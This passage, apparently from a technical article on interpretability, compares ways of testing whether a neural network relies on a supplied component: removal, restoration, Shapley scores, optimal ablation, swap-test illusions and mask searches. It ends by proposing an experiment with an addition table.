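| Working | Removed | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Removed | Removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If either route is enough on its own, the network fails only when both are removed. If the network needs both, removing either one does as much damage as removing both, so each seems to account for all of the performance. Removing only the supplied part can't distinguish a network that has another sufficient route from one that never uses the part, because the score stays at 1 in both cases.

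*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) compares this to a standard example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock alone would break it. The bottle still breaks if either rock is removed, so by the removal test neither rock broke it. Backup heads resemble a version in which Suzy's rock arrives first. Mueller notes that researchers had found backups in large language models but not yet fully redundant components that act at the same time.

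### Removing a signal and restoring it

The experimenter can also remove both routes and then restore one. The supplied part's scores are different with this method.

| Score | Either is enough | Both are needed | Each adds half | Supplied part unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from removing the supplied part | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Damage from removing both routes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gain from restoring only the supplied part | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
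| Shapley score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Removal tests whether the network needs the part, and restoration tests whether the part is enough without the other route. Let $v_{10}$ be the score with the supplied part working and the other route removed, and likewise for the other combinations. Then

$$v_{11} - v_{01} = (v_{10} - v_{00}) + I, \qquad I = v_{11} - v_{10} - v_{01} + v_{00}$$

The left side is the damage from removing the part, the bracket is the gain from restoring it, and I is the interaction between the routes. I is −1 when either route alone is enough, +1 when the network needs both, and 0 in the other two cases.

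Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) derive the same relation for language models in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, where the other route is every path around a component, including the residual stream. They ranked attention heads by removal and by restoration. On a grammar task whose paired inputs differ only in one singular or plural word, the two rankings correlated at 0.996. On the name task in GPT-2 medium, where the paired inputs are less similar, the correlation was only 0.15. The interaction disappears when later layers only add the two signals, and it was practically zero in 99 of 129 programs compiled with Tracr. A test that works well on compiled networks may therefore give misleading results on trained ones.

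The Shapley score comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the 1950s to divide a team's winnings among its members. It averages what a part adds over every order in which the parts could join. For two parts, this is the average of the removal and restoration scores:

$$\phi = \tfrac{1}{2}(v_{11} - v_{01}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(v_{10} - v_{00})$$

*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) explains that the Shapley scores of all the parts add up to the full performance, and that a part that never helps scores zero. The Shapley score therefore distinguishes a redundant part from an unused one, which single removal cannot do. But the score is 0.5 whether the network could manage without the part or would fail completely, so the two numbers being averaged are more informative than their average.

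Shapley scores also take a lot of computation, since 20 parts have more than a million combinations. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) estimates the scores by sampling, which reduces the computation by orders of magnitude. Removing the ten neurons it ranked highest for recognising carousels reduced accuracy on that class to 20%, compared with 64% when a rival method chose the ten neurons.

### Seven tests and their blind spots

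The table lists the main tests roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | Result that suggests reliance | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading values out | A probe recovers the part's result from later layers | Whether anything uses the result |
| Removing the part | Accuracy falls | Reliance that a backup conceals |
| Removing the part and another route together | Accuracy falls far more than the separate removals predict | A third route, and which route normally does the work |
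| Swap test | The answer changes to what the new value implies | Changes that training has made to the part |
| Planted errors | The answer is wrong in the same way as the part | Reliance that ends when the part's value looks implausible |
| New inputs | The network succeeds where only the routine should | A learned route that generalises equally well |
| Retraining after removal | The network takes as long to recover as one that never had the part | Which route the network used before the removal |

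Joint removal is easier with a supplied part than with a part that training produced. Testing every pair of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads takes 10,296 experiments, but a designer who knows one member of the pair needs only 144. Knowing that member also avoids the main weakness of Gong and colleagues' method, which finds backups only if the researcher first removes the right heads. If the designer also built the other route, cutting it off takes one experiment, as in the Sidechannel Independence Score for concept models.

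The last two tests reveal more about what a network can do than about what it normally does. Failure on new inputs is hard to interpret without other evidence. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) gives the example of a system that represents colour and shape separately but has rarely encountered blue. It might call a blue circle red even though its internal structure is what the designer wanted. Similarly, a network could depend on a perfect adder and still fail because an earlier layer passes it the wrong numbers.

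A retraining test needs a comparison network, because almost any network will eventually relearn a task. If a network recovers within a few updates of losing its adder, while one that never had an adder needs thousands to learn the task, the first network probably already had most of another route, though this would not show whether it had been using that route before the adder was removed.

### Planting an error in the part

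Swapping in a value from another input gives the network a wrong value for the current one. A planted error makes the part itself wrong by a known amount, so a designer can trace the network's mistakes to it. Suppose the designer changes an adder in a trained network so that every sum is 10 too high, then gives the network 1,000 problems. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Network | 10 too high | 5 too high | Correct | Other answers |
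|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 950 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 970 | 20 |
| C | 480 | 0 | 500 | 20 |
| D | 20 | 940 | 20 | 20 |
| E | 10 | 0 | 20 | 970 |

Network A relies on the adder and network B bypasses it. Network C seems to use the adder for about half of the problems, whereas network D blends it with another route on nearly every problem. The average error is close to 5 for both C and D, so the designer has to look at individual answers to tell them apart. Network E depends on the adder, since the error in the adder ruins its answers, but it does not just pass the sum along. Perhaps its two routes now give different results and later layers cannot handle the mismatch.

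Planted errors, like the swap test, distinguish a backup from a bypass. A wrong signal does not activate the backup, so the answers come out 10 too high.

The size of the error matters because a network might use the adder only when its result looks plausible, much as Granite sometimes rejected correct results from its arithmetic circuit. A designer should therefore try errors of 1 as well as 10 or 1,000, and check how often the network makes the same mistakes with the correct adder. To find redundant causes, Mueller similarly advises injecting a signal where a component is normally silent as well as removing it where the component is active.

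### Replacement values that confuse the network

All of these tests replace or remove a signal, except reading values out and trying new inputs. The change can itself cause errors. Suppose a part outputs 100 for every input and a later layer subtracts 100. The part carries no information about the input, but setting its output to zero makes every answer 100 too low, so the part looks essential.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this kind of damage spoofing, because the replacement gives later layers false or contradictory information. They distinguish it from deletion, the loss of information that the part really carried. To reduce spoofing, they replace the part's output with the constant that does the least damage:

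$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \text{average of } L\big(M(x;\, A = a),\ M(x)\big)$$

Here M(x) is the network's normal output, M(x; A = a) is its output with part A fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. In the example, the best constant is 100 and the damage is zero. No replacement that ignores the input does less damage on average than the best constant, because the expected damage from a random replacement is an average over its possible values, and none of those values does less damage than the best constant.

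Li and Janson compared ways to replace the outputs of attention heads and MLP layers on GPT-2 small's name task. For the median component, using the best constant did 33.0% as much damage as using the component's average, 17.7% as much as using its output on another input, and 11.1% as much as using zero. They reason that most of the damage measured by ordinary ablation comes from spoofing, in which the replacement gives later layers false information. The best constant can still convey some false information, and finding it takes a separate round of gradient descent for each component.

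An average can also be a value that the network never produces. If the activations of two neurons together trace out a circle, their average is the centre, which no real input produces. Swaps can have the same problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with a disc of radius r in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Taking the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. Such values are harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but they can also activate a route that the network never uses on real inputs.

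### Swaps that wake a dormant route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how a swap test can succeed through such a route. Their example is a network that copies its input x using three internal units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad \text{output} = 0\,h_1 + 2\,h_2 + 1\,h_3$$

Only the third unit carries the signal to the output. The first contains x but has no effect, and the second could affect the output but is always zero. Suppose the input is 1 and the experimenter swaps in a value from an input of 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap test succeeds perfectly, although neither of the units it changed had carried any signal to the output. It succeeds because the swap moved part of the difference between the inputs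 from the first unit into the second.

Researchers often find directions like this by searching for one that produces the expected answer when swapped. Makelov and colleagues ran such a search on the name task in GPT-2 small, using an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant. Swapping along the resulting direction reduced the right name's lead by 46.7%, but swapping the entire layer, including that direction, slightly increased the lead. When they removed the part of the direction that later layers cannot read, the reduction fell to 13.5%. The effect of a direction in the residual stream mostly survived the same removal, falling from 140.7% to 127.5%. An effect above 100% means the lead reversed.

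Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this check also rejects correct explanations. In the three-unit network, copying the third unit's value from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 gives 5, as it should. After removing the part the output cannot read, the same swap gives only 1.8, so the check flags the one unit that carries the signal. They also note that the direction in the MLP layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a null result. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a 46.7% shift still matters because several components usually contribute to the same task, and three shifts of that size would change the answer.

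The check is unreliable in the small network, but if a search finds an effect in one direction and the effect vanishes when the whole layer is swapped, it is poor evidence that the layer normally does the job. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested this danger by adding hidden routes to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The routes stayed inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed whether a successful swap had depended on them. In one test, the models had to choose "he" or "she", and the hidden routes pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. When the researchers searched for a direction in these models, between 81% and 100% of the successful swaps got most of their effect from the hidden routes.

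The results don't show how common such routes are in ordinary models. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard swaps depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. But when the search had to avoid the most obvious directions, about 30% of its successes on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B were suspicious. Liu and Chen's check caught 80% to 94% of the swaps that worked only through hidden routes of this kind, but almost none when the routes kept every neuron within its normal range. On the pronoun task, swaps that worked through a hidden route scored as more normal than genuine ones on two standard distance measures, so measuring how unusual the swapped activity looks can't replace the check.

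Designers can mostly avoid this problem because they know where the supplied part's output is and can swap all of it without searching for a direction. The risk is greater when a model has learned to represent an algorithm's variables somewhere in its own activations, as in Tracr-Injection.

### Searching a trained network for subroutines

A designer may also want to know whether training has built a second version of the supplied routine elsewhere in the network. A method from Lepori, Serre and Pavlick could help, although they used it on networks without supplied parts. They trained image networks to pick the odd one out of four pictures. In one task, three pictures showed a shape inside another shape and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. A network could learn "inside" and "touching" as separate subroutines or learn only what the combination looks like.

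After training, the researchers froze the weights and learned a mask, which keeps some weights and sets the rest to zero. They trained the mask so that the network would judge "inside" while ignoring "touching", with a penalty for each weight kept. Then they inverted the mask, removing the weights it had kept and restoring the others. If the network has a separate subroutine for "inside", it should be good at "inside" and bad at "touching" with the original mask, and the reverse with the inverted mask.

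Lepori and colleagues found this pattern in many cases, in the image networks and in a small version of BERT trained on grammatical agreement. In a task that combined "touching" with the number of shapes, a ResNet50 image network had a compact subroutine for "touching", but its counting seemed more spread out. Pretraining made BERT's subroutines more consistently separate but had no clear benefit for the image networks.

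Training a mask is a form of learning, so it can find a working subnetwork that the original network never used. The researchers therefore repeated the search on networks with random weights. Three of their results, including the one for counting, did not differ significantly from the results on the random networks. The researchers had to decide in advance which subroutines to look for, and they did not retrain the networks after removing a subroutine.

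A designer could look for a second adder by removing the supplied one and training a mask over the remaining weights to compute the sum. A small mask that worked would suggest that a second adder exists, but only if the same search failed on a similar network that had never learned to add. Even then, the designer would need to plant errors to find out whether the network normally used the second adder.

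### An experiment that would test reliance directly

None of the studies in the earlier sections varied a routine's correctness, the competition it faced and its timing together while measuring reliance throughout training. Small networks would be enough for an experiment that did. The task could be to add three numbers from 0 to 99, with a supplied table that gives the sum of the first two. A plain layered network would be better than a transformer, because a transformer's residual stream would give the numbers another path that bypasses the table.

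The designer would change four things:

- **The routine.** One table is correct. A scrambled one gives each pair of numbers the sum of some other pair, chosen at random. A partly wrong one is 10 too high for a fixed tenth of the pairs. In a fourth set of networks, a constant takes the table's place.
- **The side path.** A direct connection carries the first two numbers around the table using 0, 4, 16 or 64 internal values.
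- **The time of insertion.** The table is present from the first update, or the designer adds it after 5% of training, after 50%, or once accuracy has stopped improving.
- **Whether training can change the table.** It is frozen in half of the networks and trainable in the others.

The three tables give 96 combinations, and the networks without a table add four, one for each size of side path. Training each of these 100 combinations from five sets of random starting weights requires 500 runs. Matched networks would have the same starting weights outside the table and train on the same examples in the same order. The outputs of all the tables would have the same strength and form, so that only the values differ.

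The designer would leave a fifth of the pairs out of training, to test the network later on sums it had never seen. The tests would run on copies of the network, every 10 updates at first and less often later, because reliance can change quickly at the start, as it did in the digit experiment. Each copy would get four tests: planting errors in the table, replacing the table's output with the best constant, cutting off the side path, and doing the last two together. The table below shows how to classify a network that started with a correct table and has learned the task.

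| Condition | Planted error | Table removed | Side path cut off | Table's own sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Answers follow it | Accuracy collapses | Little change | Still correct |
| Bypass | Answers stay correct | Little change | Accuracy collapses | Still correct |
| Alteration | Answers follow it | Accuracy collapses | Little change | Changed |
| Backup | Answers follow it | Little change | Little change, but removing both is fatal | Still correct |

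The designer should set the thresholds in advance. For example, answers could count as following an error if at least 90% of them shift by the planted amount, and as ignoring it if at most 10% do. Anything in between would count as partial reliance. A network with a correct frozen table and no side path can get the first two numbers only from the table, so if it learns the task and the tests don't show reliance, something is wrong with the tests.

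If a network has a backup route, the designer could also reduce the table's signal in steps, as Ahmad and colleagues did with neurons, to see whether the backup responds gradually or switches on all at once. After the initial training, the designer would remove the table, train the network further, and compare its recovery time with that of a network that never had a table. Fading the table out, as in the experiments with safety filters, might make recovery easier.

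Comparing the correct table with the scrambled one would show how much of any benefit comes from correct values and how much from the extra connections. The partly wrong table would show whether a network can learn to use only the reliable entries. If it can, errors planted in the reliable nine-tenths of the table should appear in the answers, while errors planted in the faulty tenth should not. If timing matters as much as the theory predicts, networks with a wide side path should rely on a correct table supplied from the start but bypass the same table if it is supplied after they have learned to add.
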